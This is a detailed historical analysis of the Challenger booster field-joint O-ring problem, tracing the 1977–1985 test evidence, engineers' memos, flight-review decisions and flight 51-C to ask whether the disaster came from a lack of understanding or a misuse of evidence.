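# The Challenger O-ring evidence: what was known, what was understood and why it was not acted on

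## The booster joint, the accident and the question it left

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to a single joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster. Hot gas had leaked past the two rubber O-rings that sealed the joint, each about a quarter of an inch thick. A test in 1977 had shown the joint moving in the opposite direction to the one its designers had calculated. From November 1981, engineers had also found scorched or eroded rings in boosters recovered from the sea, at first occasionally and later on most flights. The accident has therefore become a standard case of how organizations respond to evidence that a machine is not behaving as designed.

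### The seal as designed

Two boosters flanked the External Tank, the large tank that fed liquid hydrogen and oxygen to the Shuttle's main engines. Each booster travelled by rail in four steel segments already loaded with propellant, and crews at Kennedy Space Center in Florida stacked the segments upright. The three connections they made this way are the field joints. (The nozzle joint, where the booster case meets the nozzle, had a similar pair of seals and suffered damage more often.)

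At a field joint, the bottom rim of the upper segment, called the tang, slides down into a U-shaped channel, the clevis, on the top rim of the segment below. Pins lock the two together. The O-rings lie in two grooves around the inner leg of the clevis, and the tang squeezes them as it slides into place. The primary ring sits nearer the burning propellant, and the secondary ring is a backup. Workers laid a bead of zinc chromate putty in front of both rings, against the insulation, to keep the heat away from the rubber.

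Squeezing the O-rings starts the seal, and the motor's own pressure completes it, a process engineers call pressure actuation. At ignition the rising pressure pushes the putty outward like a piston. The putty compresses the air ahead of it, and that air forces the primary ring across its groove and into the narrow gap between tang and clevis, plugging it. If the primary ring fails to seal, the pressure reaches the secondary ring and should drive it into its own gap in the same way.

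The ring has to seal quickly because the same pressure also bends the joint and opens the gap, an effect called joint rotation. Ideally the ring is in place within the first 100 to 200 milliseconds after ignition. The Commission found that the gap starts to open at ignition, opens fastest after 200 to 300 milliseconds and is fully open by about 600. By then it has grown by as much as 0.029 inches at the primary ring and 0.017 inches at the secondary. In the joint that failed, the gap probably averaged 0.004 inches before ignition, so it grew to several times its original size.

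Measurements made during the investigation showed that at low to moderate temperatures the ring's resiliency, its ability to spring back, is too slow for it to follow the metal as the gap opens. The joint therefore depended on gas pressure promptly reaching the right side of the ring, and two things could prevent this. A ring squeezed very tightly flattens until it touches all three walls of its groove, leaving no space for gas to get behind it and push. The putty could also hold the gas back for too long. In one test, putty conditioned in humid air kept the pressure off the primary ring for 530 milliseconds at 75 °F. In tests at 20 °F the delay was 1.9 seconds, long after the gap would have opened fully.

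Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had based the joint on that of the Air Force's Titan III rocket, which had an excellent record. The Commission explained that on the Titan, the insulation of one segment pressed tightly against the insulation of the next, and the single O-ring behind it did not have to withstand most of the pressure. But on the Shuttle booster, only putty stood in front of the O-rings. Even so, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings.

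### Erosion and blow-by

Hot gas did touch the rubber, because putty develops holes. Some form during assembly and others during the leak check, when technicians pump gas between the two rings to see whether they hold it. The check also pushes the primary ring backwards, away from its sealing position. At ignition, hot gas shoots through any hole in a thin jet. But a hole also lets the pressure through on time, so changing the putty to prevent jets could delay the pressure, and changing it to prevent delays could make the jets worse.

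The jet's effect depends on whether the ring has already sealed. If it has, the jet strikes the face of the ring and eats some of it away. This damage, called impingement erosion, is limited, even though it looks alarming on a part that flame should never reach. The jet stops once gas has filled the small pocket in front of the ring, so engineers could calculate a worst case and compare it with how much rubber a ring can lose and still hold pressure.

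Blow-by erosion happens when the ring has not yet sealed. Gas keeps flowing past the ring and strips rubber from its edge. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, told the Commission that rubber disappears much faster this way, and he described the process as a race between eroding and sealing. The ring burns while it is still moving into place. If it seats in time, the flow stops, and the crew that takes the booster apart finds some missing rubber and black soot in the grease behind the primary ring. If it does not, the ring keeps shrinking while the gap it must fill keeps widening, and nothing in the joint stops the erosion.

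A flight could return safely with either kind of damage. A pit in a ring that had sealed was evidence about how much rubber the ring could lose and still seal, while soot behind the ring was evidence that it had sealed late. Cold delays sealing further. The Commission's tests found that a compressed ring was about five times more responsive at 75 °F than at 30 °F.

### Marshall, Thiokol and the reviews

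NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the boosters. It had never run a solid-fuel motor program before, and this motor was the largest ever produced in the United States. Thiokol won the contract in November 1973, largely on cost.

Before each launch, problems were supposed to be reported up a chain called the Flight Readiness Review. Thiokol reported to Marshall (Level III), which reported to the Shuttle program office at Johnson Space Center in Houston (Level II). The review then went to NASA Headquarters in Washington (Level I). Officials at the top saw O-ring damage only as the people below them chose to present it.

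NASA also graded each part by what its failure would do. Criticality 1 meant that failure could destroy the vehicle and that the part had no backup. Criticality 1R meant that failure could have the same consequence but that the part had redundant hardware (the "R"). Which label fit a field joint depended on whether the secondary ring would still seal if the primary ring failed after the joint had begun to bend.

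### 28 January 1986

Accounts of the accident quote several temperatures that are easily confused. The air at the launch pad fell to 24 °F that morning and had risen to 36 °F by the launch at 11:38. The joint's steel had stood in the cold all night, and the sun was warming only one side of the booster. The Commission estimated the coldest point on the failed joint at 28 °F, give or take 5 degrees, and the sunlit side of the same booster at about 50 °F. These are calculated values, and the Commission's report is slightly inconsistent about them. Its table of O-ring damage lists 31 °F for the flight.

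The coldest earlier launch was flight 51-C in January 1985, with a calculated joint temperature of 53 °F. NASA (1986), the report of the agency's own accident analysis team, gives 51 °F instead. That may be an air temperature mislabelled as a joint temperature, since the Commission described the air on the day of Challenger's last launch (51-L) as 15 degrees colder than at any previous launch, which also gives 51 °F for the coldest earlier one. Either way, Challenger's joint was far colder than on any earlier flight. Even if both joint estimates were 5 degrees off in the directions that narrow the gap, Challenger's joint would have been at 33 °F and 51-C's at 48 °F, still 15 degrees apart.

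The first sign of trouble was dark smoke, which cameras recorded near the lowest field joint of the right booster 0.678 seconds after ignition. More puffs followed at about three a second, roughly the rate at which the boosters flex at lift-off, so the gap was probably opening and closing slightly as the booster flexed. The puffs stopped after about two and a half seconds, and no leak was visible for most of the next minute. The Commission could not tell whether the leak continued unseen or whether aluminum oxide and other debris from the burning propellant plugged the hole for a while.

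From about 37 seconds the Shuttle flew through strong gusts, and by NASA's account the boosters' steering system worked harder than on any earlier flight, though within its design limits. If a fragile plug was holding the joint shut, the strain could have broken it. A flame appeared at 58.8 seconds. It grew into a plume that reached the External Tank and, at 64.7 seconds, breached the hydrogen tank inside. At 72.2 seconds the lower strut holding the booster to the tank came loose and the booster began to swivel. The hydrogen tank gave way about a second later, then the oxygen tank, and the vehicle broke up at just over 73 seconds. The orbiter came apart mainly under aerodynamic and inertial forces. Both boosters emerged from the cloud and flew on until the range safety officer destroyed them at 110 seconds.

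Salvage crews later recovered pieces from both sides of the joint with a large hole burned through them, close to where the smoke and flame had appeared on camera. Several conditions at that spot were unfavorable. It was near the coldest point on the joint and near one of the two places where tang and clevis had fitted most tightly at assembly, though the segments may have relaxed in the seven weeks between assembly and launch. A nearby strut to the External Tank would also have widened the gap there by a further 10 to 20 percent.

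Cold did most harm to an O-ring that the metal had already jammed into its groove. Investigators found this by building small-scale rigs that opened a gap at the speed of the real joint and running them at different temperatures. When the gap started at 0.020 inches, the rings sealed in most tests even at 25 °F. When it started at 0.004 inches, as it probably did on Challenger, they failed at 25 °F, were marginal at 40 and 50 °F, and sealed consistently without blow-by only at 55 °F. Ice may have contributed too. About seven inches of rain had fallen on the Shuttle while it stood on the pad, and tests showed that water freezing in the joint could push the secondary ring off its seat. The tests help explain the failure but don't show that it was certain, because the rigs could not reproduce a full-sized joint and other joints on the same flight had similar combinations of cold and tight fit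 without any visible leak.

### Lack of understanding, or misuse of evidence?

One reading of the history before the accident is that nobody understood the seal well enough to see the danger. In this view, engineers had puzzling damage and a partial theory of it, each safe return seemed to support the theory, and the cold launch exposed something the theory had left out. The other reading is that the evidence was sufficient and the organization misused it. In that case, people at Thiokol and Marshall knew the joint was dangerous, but their warnings were softened, delayed or overruled before they reached the people who could have stopped the flights.

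The official documents give some support to both. NASA conceded that before the accident no one designing or evaluating the joint had recognized that the putty might hold back the motor's pressure. This was a gap in understanding about a step on which the seal depended. But the Commission gave a different reason for calling the decision to launch flawed. The people who made it did not know the recent history of O-ring trouble, or that Thiokol had at first advised in writing against launching below 53 °F. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

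Elsewhere the Commission wrote that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Only the first of these is a failure to understand, because managers had to notice the risk before they could accept it. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, summarizes the Commission as finding that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. If managers knew this and kept flying, they misused the evidence. The claim that they should have known needs a separate argument about what a competent reader would have concluded from the data.

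Lack of understanding looks more likely if competent engineers disagreed in good faith about what the joint was doing, if their predictions kept failing in ways they could not explain, and if even the people who opposed the launch could not say at what temperature the seal would fail. Misuse of the evidence looks more likely if someone described the right failure in writing before it happened, if people preparing briefings left out data they had, or if managers dismissed an objection without answering it. It also matters who knew what, because an engineer in Utah could understand the danger while an official in Washington had never heard of it. In that case the organization had the evidence, but the person deciding did not.

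Part of the disagreement is about how well people must understand a problem before deciding to stop flying. One view is that nobody needed a theory of the seal, because hot gas was reaching a part it was never supposed to reach, and the failure of that part could kill the crew. The other is that complex machines produce surprises all the time, and a program that grounds itself for each one will not fly. Any judgment between these views has to rest on the evidence that Marshall and Thiokol had on the night before the launch. That excludes the putty tests and small-scale sealing tests described above, which help explain why the joint failed but came after the accident.

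## 1977 to 1984: tests and early flights contradict the design

### The 1977 water-pressure test

In September 1977 a Thiokol test showed that pressure inside the motor bent tang and clevis apart. The company's engineers had calculated that it would push them together and squeeze the O-rings harder. For the test, they filled a motor case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor, mainly to find out whether the steel was strong enough, which it was. They detected the bending with instruments attached to the leak-check port, a small hole between the two O-rings. Arnold Thompson, Thiokol's supervisor of structures, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the joint had opened by as much as 0.052 inches at the primary ring. At normal motor pressure it opens less, up to 0.029 inches.

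The joint bends because it is thicker and stiffer than the case walls on either side. Pressure makes the thin walls bulge outward, which levers the tang away from the inner leg of the clevis. *The Challenger Accident*, the chapter on the disaster in NASA's history of Marshall, gives several reasons why the Shuttle joint was more flexible than the Titan joint it copied. The case was wider, the pressure inside it was a third higher, and the tang had to be longer to make room for a second O-ring, the backup. The longer tang let the joint bend more, and the bending could disable the backup ring.

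Both rings leaked during the test, and engineers who took the joint apart found them pinched and cut. Thiokol blamed the test procedure. Its engineers had pressurized and depressurized the case 20 times with the same rings in place, and the leaks came only in the last cycles. They thought each cycle had pushed the rubber a little further into the gap until it failed, whereas a flight would pressurize the rings only once. They proposed preventing leaks through careful assembly and shims, U-shaped metal clips that fit between the tang and the outer leg of the clevis and keep the rings squeezed. They planned no further test to determine how far the joint opened.

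Thiokol also fired seven complete motors on the ground between July 1977 and February 1980 and found no leak in any of them. But these static firings tested the joint less severely than a launch did. After assembling a test motor, engineers crawled through the hollow core of the propellant and packed extra putty into any holes. Nobody did this for flight motors, so the firings could not show what hot gas would do once it got through the putty.

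### The Ray and Miller memos

Engineers at Marshall drew the opposite conclusion from the same test. Glenn Eudy, the center's chief engineer for the motor, had written in early September that he would prefer to correct the design. On 21 October Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer who became the joint's most persistent critic, called leaving the joint unchanged "unacceptable", because the tang could move outward far enough to make the seal leak. Ray thought shims left too much room for error during assembly, and wrote that redesigning the tang was the best long-term remedy.

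Ray then wrote two memos that his superior John Miller, head of Marshall's solid motor branch, signed and sent to Eudy. The first, dated 9 January 1978, was largely about how tightly the metal should squeeze the rings. The seal industry recommended flattening a ring by at least 15 percent, and Ray wanted Marshall to hold Thiokol to that standard. He called proper shims and good rings mandatory to prevent "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure".

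That summer, pressure tests on another case, filled with oil, again showed the joint opening further than expected. Some oil got past the rings. Thiokol gave much the same explanation as before, adding that the test pressure was higher than in flight, that very little oil had escaped and that the case had never lost pressure. It also questioned the accuracy of the instruments that measured the gap. Ray thought the measurements were accurate and conclusive. He later testified that the primary ring had been squeezing out into the gap and that the secondary ring had come off its seat altogether.

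The second memo, dated 19 January 1979, called Thiokol's defense of the joint "completely unacceptable" on three grounds. Joint rotation forced the primary ring to seal by bulging into a large gap, which broke industry and government rules for using O-rings. The rotation could also leave the secondary ring touching nothing. Finally, Thiokol's contract required every high-pressure seal in the case to be verifiable, but tests had shown the secondary seal to be unsatisfactory.

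Two weeks later Ray took the measurements to two O-ring manufacturers: Precision Rubber Products, which had no part in the Shuttle program, and Parker Seal, which supplied the booster's rings. People at both companies told him that the gap was larger than any in their experience. Precision's staff wanted more tests, and Parker's were surprised that the seal had worked so well. According to *The Challenger Accident*, Parker's engineers also thought the O-ring was having to perform beyond its intended design and suggested considering a different type of seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident attributed that opinion to Precision, probably wrongly, since Ray's account of the Precision visit, reproduced in the Commission's *Report to the President* (1986), does not mention it.

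None of this changed the design. The Commission found no reply from Eudy to Miller, and Thiokol apparently never received copies of the memos, though George Hardy, then manager of the booster project at Marshall, received the second. Ray, however, told investigators that communication at Marshall was very good and that he felt free to telephone anybody. His colleagues kept up the argument for years and lost it. Miller said that someone in his position did not "push the point", and Ben Powers, another engineer in the group, said they had accepted that the joint would not change and did the best they could with it. The engineers wanted a new joint in hardware built for later missions, but they did not recommend grounding the existing motors.

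Their managers sided with Thiokol because they thought the static firings outweighed a few leaks in pressure tests, and because Marshall's experience was in liquid-fuel rockets. William Lucas, the center's director, later said that Marshall did not consider itself expert in solid rockets and relied heavily on Thiokol. It was reasonable to defer to a specialist firm, but less so once the seal makers, who knew more than Thiokol about O-rings, had sided with Ray.

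The dispute came up again in 1980, before the first flight, when NASA appointed a committee to judge whether the whole Shuttle was fit to fly. Its propulsion members pointed out that the joint's leak check pushed the primary O-ring the wrong way and that nobody was sure what the putty did. They asked for a burst test with one of the two O-rings removed, and for motor firings with the propellant at temperatures from 40 to 90 °F. NASA replied that the tests already done, together with those under way on a new lightweight case, were sufficient, and the committee accepted this along with NASA's assurance that larger O-rings and thicker shims gave an adequate safety factor.

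Its report also recorded a telephone call in which someone said the second ring was mainly for testing the first, and that redundancy was not a requirement. Hardy told the Commission this idea was "totally foreign" to him. So months before the first launch, people in the program were giving different answers about what the backup ring was for.

### From Criticality 1R to Criticality 1

In November 1980 NASA approved a Criticality 1R label for the field joint, which counted the secondary ring as a working backup. But Thiokol wrote in the supporting text that joint rotation took the squeeze off the secondary ring once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. If the primary failed after that, it was "not known" whether the secondary would seal. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole Shuttle program at the time of the accident, said that based on this wording, he would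 have called the joint Criticality 1. To support the 1R label, Thiokol also cited the 1977 burst test, in which both rings had leaked, as evidence that the secondary could keep sealing under repeated pressure after the primary had failed.

High-pressure O-ring tests in May 1982 and tests of the lightweight case finally convinced Marshall's managers that Ray was right about the secondary ring. On 17 December 1982 they changed the label to Criticality 1. The new entry listed loss of the mission, vehicle and crew as the result of a leak.

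NASA's rules required most Shuttle systems to survive a failure and still bring the flight home. A joint that could not rely on its backup ring broke that rule, so the program needed a waiver to keep flying it. The technical case for the waiver drew on a paper by Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, and mostly concerned how well a single ring could work. In the laboratory, O-rings had held 1,600 pounds per square inch (psi) across uniform gaps of an eighth of an inch and more. The Titan's joints had one ring each, and 1,076 of them had sealed without a failure. In eight static firings and five Shuttle flights, 180 joints, 54 of them field joints, had shown no evidence of leakage.

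The figure of 54 equals the number of field joints in eight test motors and ten flight boosters, which had three each. It must therefore include the six field joints of the fourth flight, which nobody inspected because the boosters were lost at sea. It must also include a joint on the second flight in which hot gas had burned the primary ring. That joint counted as a success because it had not leaked, although the gas was never supposed to touch the ring.

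Glynn Lunney, the Shuttle program manager in Houston, quickly approved the change after a telephone conversation with Lawrence Mulloy, who had taken over from Hardy as Marshall's booster manager. Lunney did not convene the board that normally ruled on such matters. At NASA Headquarters, L. Michael Weeks signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, and the sixth Shuttle flight lifted off a week later. Aldrich and a colleague told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied that the two were connected.

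Statements after the accident showed that almost everyone who handled the change had still believed the backup ring would work. Lunney said he had assumed there would be two seals most of the time. Weeks said the booster had seemed one of the "least worrisome" parts of the Shuttle. McIntosh, who had written the case for flying on one ring, thought the joint already qualified for a 1R rating. Some documents still listed the joint as 1R five weeks after Challenger was lost.

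Judson Lovingood, deputy head of Marshall's Shuttle office, gave the clearest account of this belief. He said the secondary ring would fail only if two conditions occurred together. The parts of a joint had to be at extremes of their permitted sizes that left the secondary ring with too little squeeze, and the primary ring had to fail late, after roughly the first 170 milliseconds, when the joint had already bent. He considered both rings available in any other case. On this view, Criticality 1 accurately described a rare worst case, and *The Challenger Accident* defends the managers on that ground.

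The Commission thought the position contradictory and observed that the official entry did not mention worst-case dimensions. That is a little unfair, because the entry did state that the gap would open too far only "in some cases". A bigger problem was that nobody had established how rare those cases were. That depended on how far the joint opened, which Ray and Thiokol still disagreed about. McIntosh relied on a test of the lightweight case that showed a total movement of 0.030 inches, which he argued was too little to unseat the secondary ring. Ray and Miller rejected Thiokol's calculations. The two sides agreed to settle the dispute with a "referee" test, which was still unfinished when Challenger flew. The analysis also dealt only with the shape of the metal, and nobody asked whether the rubber could spring back fast enough to follow it or whether cold would slow it down.

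Marshall was developing a remedy for joint rotation. In May 1982 NASA chose Hercules to make a lighter booster case out of graphite fiber and epoxy, so that the Shuttle could carry heavier military payloads. The case still needed steel joints, and Hercules added a lip to the tang that hooked over the inner leg of the clevis and stopped the joint from opening. Ray remembered much opposition to this "capture feature" from engineers who did not understand joint rotation, especially at Thiokol. Marshall's engineers discussed adding it to the steel boosters too, but decided to wait for test results, and the first full-scale firing came only in October 1984. By the end of 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that rotation could disable the backup O-ring, and they had a design that would prevent it, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the delay very well. They waited because they thought the existing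 joint was good enough.

### Holes in the putty

The second flight, STS-2, flew in November 1981. When workers took its right booster apart, they found that hot gas had eroded the primary ring of the lowest field joint to a depth of 0.053 inches. No field joint had deeper erosion before the Challenger accident, and the joint was in the same position as the one that failed on Challenger. Marshall notified NASA Headquarters, and the Commission's source for the damage is a December 1981 memo to NASA's Administrator, James Beggs, from James Abrahamson, who ran the space flight office there. But nobody raised the erosion at any level of the Flight Readiness Review for STS-3, so the people who cleared that flight never had to decide in the review whether it mattered. Marshall also did not enter the erosion in its problem-tracking system.

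Marshall's engineers attributed the O-ring damage to gas that had come through a hole in the putty about as wide as a pencil. They thought heat and humidity during assembly had made the putty tacky, and the damage seemed manageable because they expected that refrigerating the putty beforehand would fix the problem. After running tests, Thiokol reported in April 1983 that a hole of this kind had probably caused the damage by concentrating the gas into a jet that struck one point on the ring.

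By then the maker of the putty had stopped producing it, so NASA switched to a brand from the Randolph Products Company, first used on the eighth flight in August 1983. Workers found the new putty harder to pack into the joint, and it protected the rings less from heat. It also interfered with the leak check. Under the 1980 procedure, technicians pumped the space between the two rings up to 50 psi, watched the gauge for ten minutes and rejected the joint if it lost 1 psi. A faulty primary ring could pass this check because the putty could block the gas that leaked past the ring and keep the pressure from dropping.

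Marshall and Thiokol raised the leak-test pressure in the field joints to 100 psi and then to 200 psi, starting in February 1984 with the tenth shuttle flight, which was numbered 41-B under NASA's new system. At 200 psi the gas would break through the putty, so a joint could pass only if its primary O-ring sealed. But the higher pressure also made it more likely that the test would leave a hole in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the ring at ignition.

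The Commission saw the effect in the flight record. It wrote that after the change to 200 psi, over half of missions had field-joint damage, and it gave percentages for the nozzle joint, where the pressure went up later. Its flight-by-flight list of damage does not quite support this. The table below uses that list to count damage on the 24 flights before Challenger's last. A ring marked by heat counts as damaged even if it lost no rubber.

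| Joint | Leak-check pressure | Flights | Flights with damage | Share | Figure in the Commission's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 50 or 100 psi | 9 | 1 | 11% | 1 in 9 flights |
| Field | 200 psi | 15 | 6 | 40% | over half |
| Nozzle | 50 psi | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 12% |
| Nozzle | 100 psi | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 56% |
| Nozzle | 200 psi | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 88% |

One of the six field-joint cases, on flight 41-C, was a heat mark with no measurable erosion. Without it, the count is 5 of 15, or a third. "Over half" does fit the record at the end of 1984, when three of the first five flights at 200 psi had shown some damage, and may come from an earlier count. *The Challenger Accident* repeats the phrase without comment.

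The field-joint numbers are too small to prove much. Excluding the fourth flight, whose boosters nobody could inspect, there was damage on 1 of 8 flights before the pressure change and 6 of 15 after it. If pressure made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The nozzle figures are much more convincing. There was damage on 1 of 7 flights at 50 psi and 12 of 16 at the higher pressures, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than one time in eighty. But the new putty was introduced at almost the same time as the higher pressures, so the flight record cannot fully separate their effects.

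Engineers suspected the leak check even without the statistics. In April 1984 Brian Russell, who managed systems engineering for the boosters at Thiokol, concluded that the check's higher pressure might be making erosion more likely. He and Mulloy told the Commission that they had understood this. They kept the pressure high because they thought an undetected bad ring was worse than a somewhat burned good one. This was sensible as long as there was a firm limit to how badly a ring could burn.

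### How much erosion could a ring survive?

Erosion on flight 41-B made the limit an urgent question. It was 0.040 inches deep in one field joint and 0.039 inches deep in a nozzle joint, and this time Thiokol filed a problem report. On 28 February 1984 Miller warned Hardy that if the putty failed as a heat barrier, both rings could burn and the joint could fail catastrophically. The next day Keith Coates, another Marshall engineer, objected to Thiokol's case for continuing to fly because Thiokol had not shown how well an eroded ring would seal and Ray did not accept its figures for joint rotation.

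Thiokol answered the first objection on 8 March, at one of the Marshall reviews for the next flight, 41-C. It calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had sealed at 3,000 psi, about three times motor pressure. The original standard had allowed no erosion, but Marshall recorded that erosion was no constraint on future launches because the calculated maximum was less than the test ring had lost. Headquarters agreed before the end of the month. The Commission found from the review papers that this was the first time anyone at a Flight Readiness Review had called erosion "acceptable". By September Mulloy was using the word "allowable".

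The gap between 0.090 and 0.095 inches is 0.005 inches, a margin of about 5 percent. That sounds alarming for a part on which seven lives depended, but it probably understates the strength of the ring. Thiokol had shown that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal, without finding the point at which it would fail. A later figure was more generous, since a ring had also sealed with 0.125 inches missing. After the accident Mulloy compared this with the 0.053 inches seen on STS-2 and claimed a margin of "a factor of two and a half". (The exact ratio is nearer 2.4.)

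Mulloy changed both numbers in that comparison. He replaced the tolerance of 0.095 inches with 0.125, which was reasonable if the test was sound. But he also replaced the worst erosion the analysis predicted, 0.090 inches, with the worst anyone had yet seen. A tolerance of 0.125 inches is only 1.4 times the predicted erosion. The worst erosion seen so far was a poor guide to the worst possible, because the strength of the jet depended on what kind of hole happened to form in the putty. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, later compared this habit of taking comfort from past flights to Russian roulette.

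It is not clear when Thiokol first had the larger number, 0.125 inches. Mulloy told the Commission that it came from hot-gas tests after the 41-C review. But the Commission found that the justification for flying the lightweight case on the sixth flight, in 1983, cited a test in which a ring with 0.125 inches cut away sealed at 3,000 psi. If both statements are right, there were two tests, and the 1984 reviewers based their decision on the weaker of two results already available.

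Both versions of the margin assume that the primary O-ring would seal promptly, which was in doubt. That assumption matters more than the choice of numbers. The 0.090-inch limit came from an analysis of impingement erosion, in which the ring has already sealed, and it set no limit on blow-by erosion. Mulloy himself said that 0.090 inches was the most a ring could lose "if the primary O-ring seals". The laboratory tests showed that a ring already missing some rubber could hold pressure, but not how much rubber a ring would lose before it sealed. In 1985 a nozzle ring that never sealed lost 0.171 inches, well over the 0.090-inch limit.

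A small warning had come well before that, in August 1984, when flight 41-D returned with soot behind the primary ring of a nozzle joint. This was the first blow-by in either kind of joint. There was very little soot, and the ring had evidently sealed in the end, but gas had got past it first, and the analysis behind the 0.090-inch limit did not cover that. Mulloy made his statement that erosion was "allowable" at the reviews for the next flight.

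### Morefield's memo and the 1984 action item

The day after Thiokol presented its margin at Marshall, George Morefield, who had been in the room, wrote to Mulloy. Morefield was chief engineer of United Space Boosters, a company that worked on the boosters, and he knew the history of the Titan. He wrote that the Shuttle was not unique, because Titan test motors had shown hot gas breaking through the putty at a single point. But the Titan was better able to withstand it. Its insulation often held back the gas so well that no pressure reached some of the O-rings. The Titan was also narrower, so there was less space to fill in front of the ring. The pressure therefore evened out sooner, and the jet of gas had less time to melt the rubber.

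Morefield noted that the Titan had flown more than a thousand of these joints without a failure. The 1983 waiver had relied on the same record, but Morefield concluded from it that a Shuttle joint was more likely to fail than a Titan joint, especially when the secondary ring "may not be totally effective". He accepted that Thiokol had shown enough rubber left on the primary ring to seal the joint. But he worried that the primary ring might burn through, and that gas would then also reach the secondary ring through a single hole.

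He proposed a panel to study the putty, which he called "lucky putty" because nobody seemed sure what it was for. He wanted to know whether it was needed at all and, if engineers could not bring themselves to give it up, whether they could build six or eight openings into it so that pressure reached the ring evenly instead of in one jet. Thiokol's tests that year gave some support to doing without it. Its engineers fired a small five-inch motor for three seconds at a time into a chamber holding a piece of O-ring. The ring suffered no damage when there was no putty. With putty in place, the damage was worst when the hole was small and the space behind it large. But these were small-scale tests, and the engineers disagreed about how realistic they were. In July Powers told Thiokol that NASA would not accept removing the putty.

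In 1984 competent engineers disagreed about what the joint needed, and those at Marshall pressed for a change. This differs from the picture people often take from the night before the launch, of worried engineers at Thiokol and complacent officials at Marshall. On 7 June, Marshall engineers including Ray told Thiokol by telephone that the design had to change. The Thiokol group, which included Roger Boisjoly, later the best-known opponent of the launch, discussed it and could not agree that a change was mandatory. When Thiokol suggested a few weeks later that no more tests were necessary, Powers refused to accept that.

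In January 1984, before 41-B flew, Abrahamson, at NASA headquarters, complained to Lucas that NASA was flying solid motors whose basic design and test results it did not understand well. After the 41-B damage reached the top-level review, Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, ordered a formal review of how crews sealed the field and nozzle joints. The order went to Mulloy on 5 April 1984. According to the Commission, NASA marked the order as outside the Flight Readiness Review, so nobody had to finish the work before 41-C launched the next day.

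Marshall passed the order on and asked Thiokol to find the cause of the erosion and to say whether it was acceptable, and if so why. On 4 May Thiokol sent back a plan to test the putty, the leak-check pressure and how the segments fitted together. Marshall had wanted the matter finished by 30 May. Then Mark and Abrahamson left NASA, and the pressure from Headquarters eased. In March 1985 Marshall's engineers were still complaining that Thiokol had done nothing about an earlier request, from December 1983, for data on how the leak check affected the putty. The full answer to Mark's order came at a briefing in Washington on 19 August 1985, more than 16 months and nine Shuttle flights after the order.

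## 1985: a cold launch and a seal that failed outside the model

### Flight 51-C

Flight 51-C lifted off on 24 January 1985, after what Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Its O-rings were at a calculated temperature of 53 °F. The two previous flights had come back with no O-ring damage, but on 51-C hot gas got past the primary ring in four joints, two of them field joints. *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, called this blow-by the worst on any Shuttle flight.

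The center field joint of the right booster had the worst damage. Gas had eroded the primary ring to a depth of 0.038 inches and blackened the grease behind it over an arc of 110 degrees. It had also heated 29.5 inches of the secondary ring without removing any rubber. No earlier flight had shown an effect of heat on a secondary ring. In the left booster's forward field joint, the erosion was only 0.010 inches deep, but the black grease covered about 80 degrees. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's seal specialist, compared its color to coal. Chemical analysis found remains of the putty and the O-ring in the grease.

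The soot on 51-C set it apart from earlier flights because it showed that the rings had sealed late. Until then, the only blow-by in these joints had been a trace of soot in one nozzle joint. The erosion on 51-C was not unusually deep. A field-joint ring on the second Shuttle flight had lost more rubber, and Thiokol's calculated limit was more than twice the depth found on 51-C. The reviews had judged damage by its depth, which was a poor measure of late sealing.

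On 31 January, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, sent an urgent message to Lawrence Wear, who managed the solid rocket motor under him. Mulloy wanted the next Flight Readiness Review to cover every case of erosion and blow-by so far, along with the "limiting mechanism" for gas flowing past the primary ring. He was right to ask about the mechanism, because the existing limit applied only to rings that had sealed. If Thiokol did not have all the answers that day, he wanted to see the logic on a chart with blanks to be filled in.

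### From eighteen pages to one chart

The next flight was to be 51-E, and the O-ring analysis went up through its reviews over three weeks.

| Date in 1985 | Review for 51-E | O-ring material presented |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Motor review, Marshall | First description of the field-joint damage; nobody had yet opened the nozzle joints |
| 8 February | Booster review, Marshall | Thiokol's full analysis, with low temperature as a factor |
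| 12 February | Shuttle Projects Office, Marshall | 18 pages, still including low temperature |
| 14 February | Center review, Marshall | No detailed account |
| 21 February | Level I, NASA Headquarters | One or two charts, with no mention of temperature |

Thiokol's 8 February analysis was its most detailed so far, and the first at a readiness review to connect O-ring damage with temperature. Thiokol concluded that low temperature had "enhanced probability of blow-by", that the next flight could behave the same way, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable".

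At Level I, Mulloy presented the damage as an acceptable risk because of "limited exposure and redundancy", and cited the review for flight 41-C a year earlier. Both arguments were weak. NASA had officially stopped counting on the secondary ring in a field joint two years before, although Thiokol still called it redundant based on the hardware's actual dimensions. The 41-C review had relied on the calculated erosion limit for rings that sealed promptly, but Headquarters was now accepting late sealing on the same argument.

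The Commission's accounts differ slightly on how much Headquarters saw. *An Accident Rooted in History*, its chapter on the joint, describes one chart, while the appendix on the reviews lists two. The Commission's statement that temperature was missing refers to the written material, because it received a videotape of Mulloy's presentation only after publishing its report.

Each review is supposed to condense the one below it, and Mulloy evidently thought the joint was safe, so the shortening does not prove that he meant to hide anything. But temperature was the most useful detail to keep, because it was the new finding, it would have taken one line, and Headquarters could have acted on it by waiting for a warmer day. The phrase about Florida's history may have made the cold seem too rare to matter. Wear said at the Commission's hearing of 2 May 1986 that Thiokol and Marshall engineers had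 agreed that another launch in the same conditions would be acceptable, but that agreement did not cover a colder launch.

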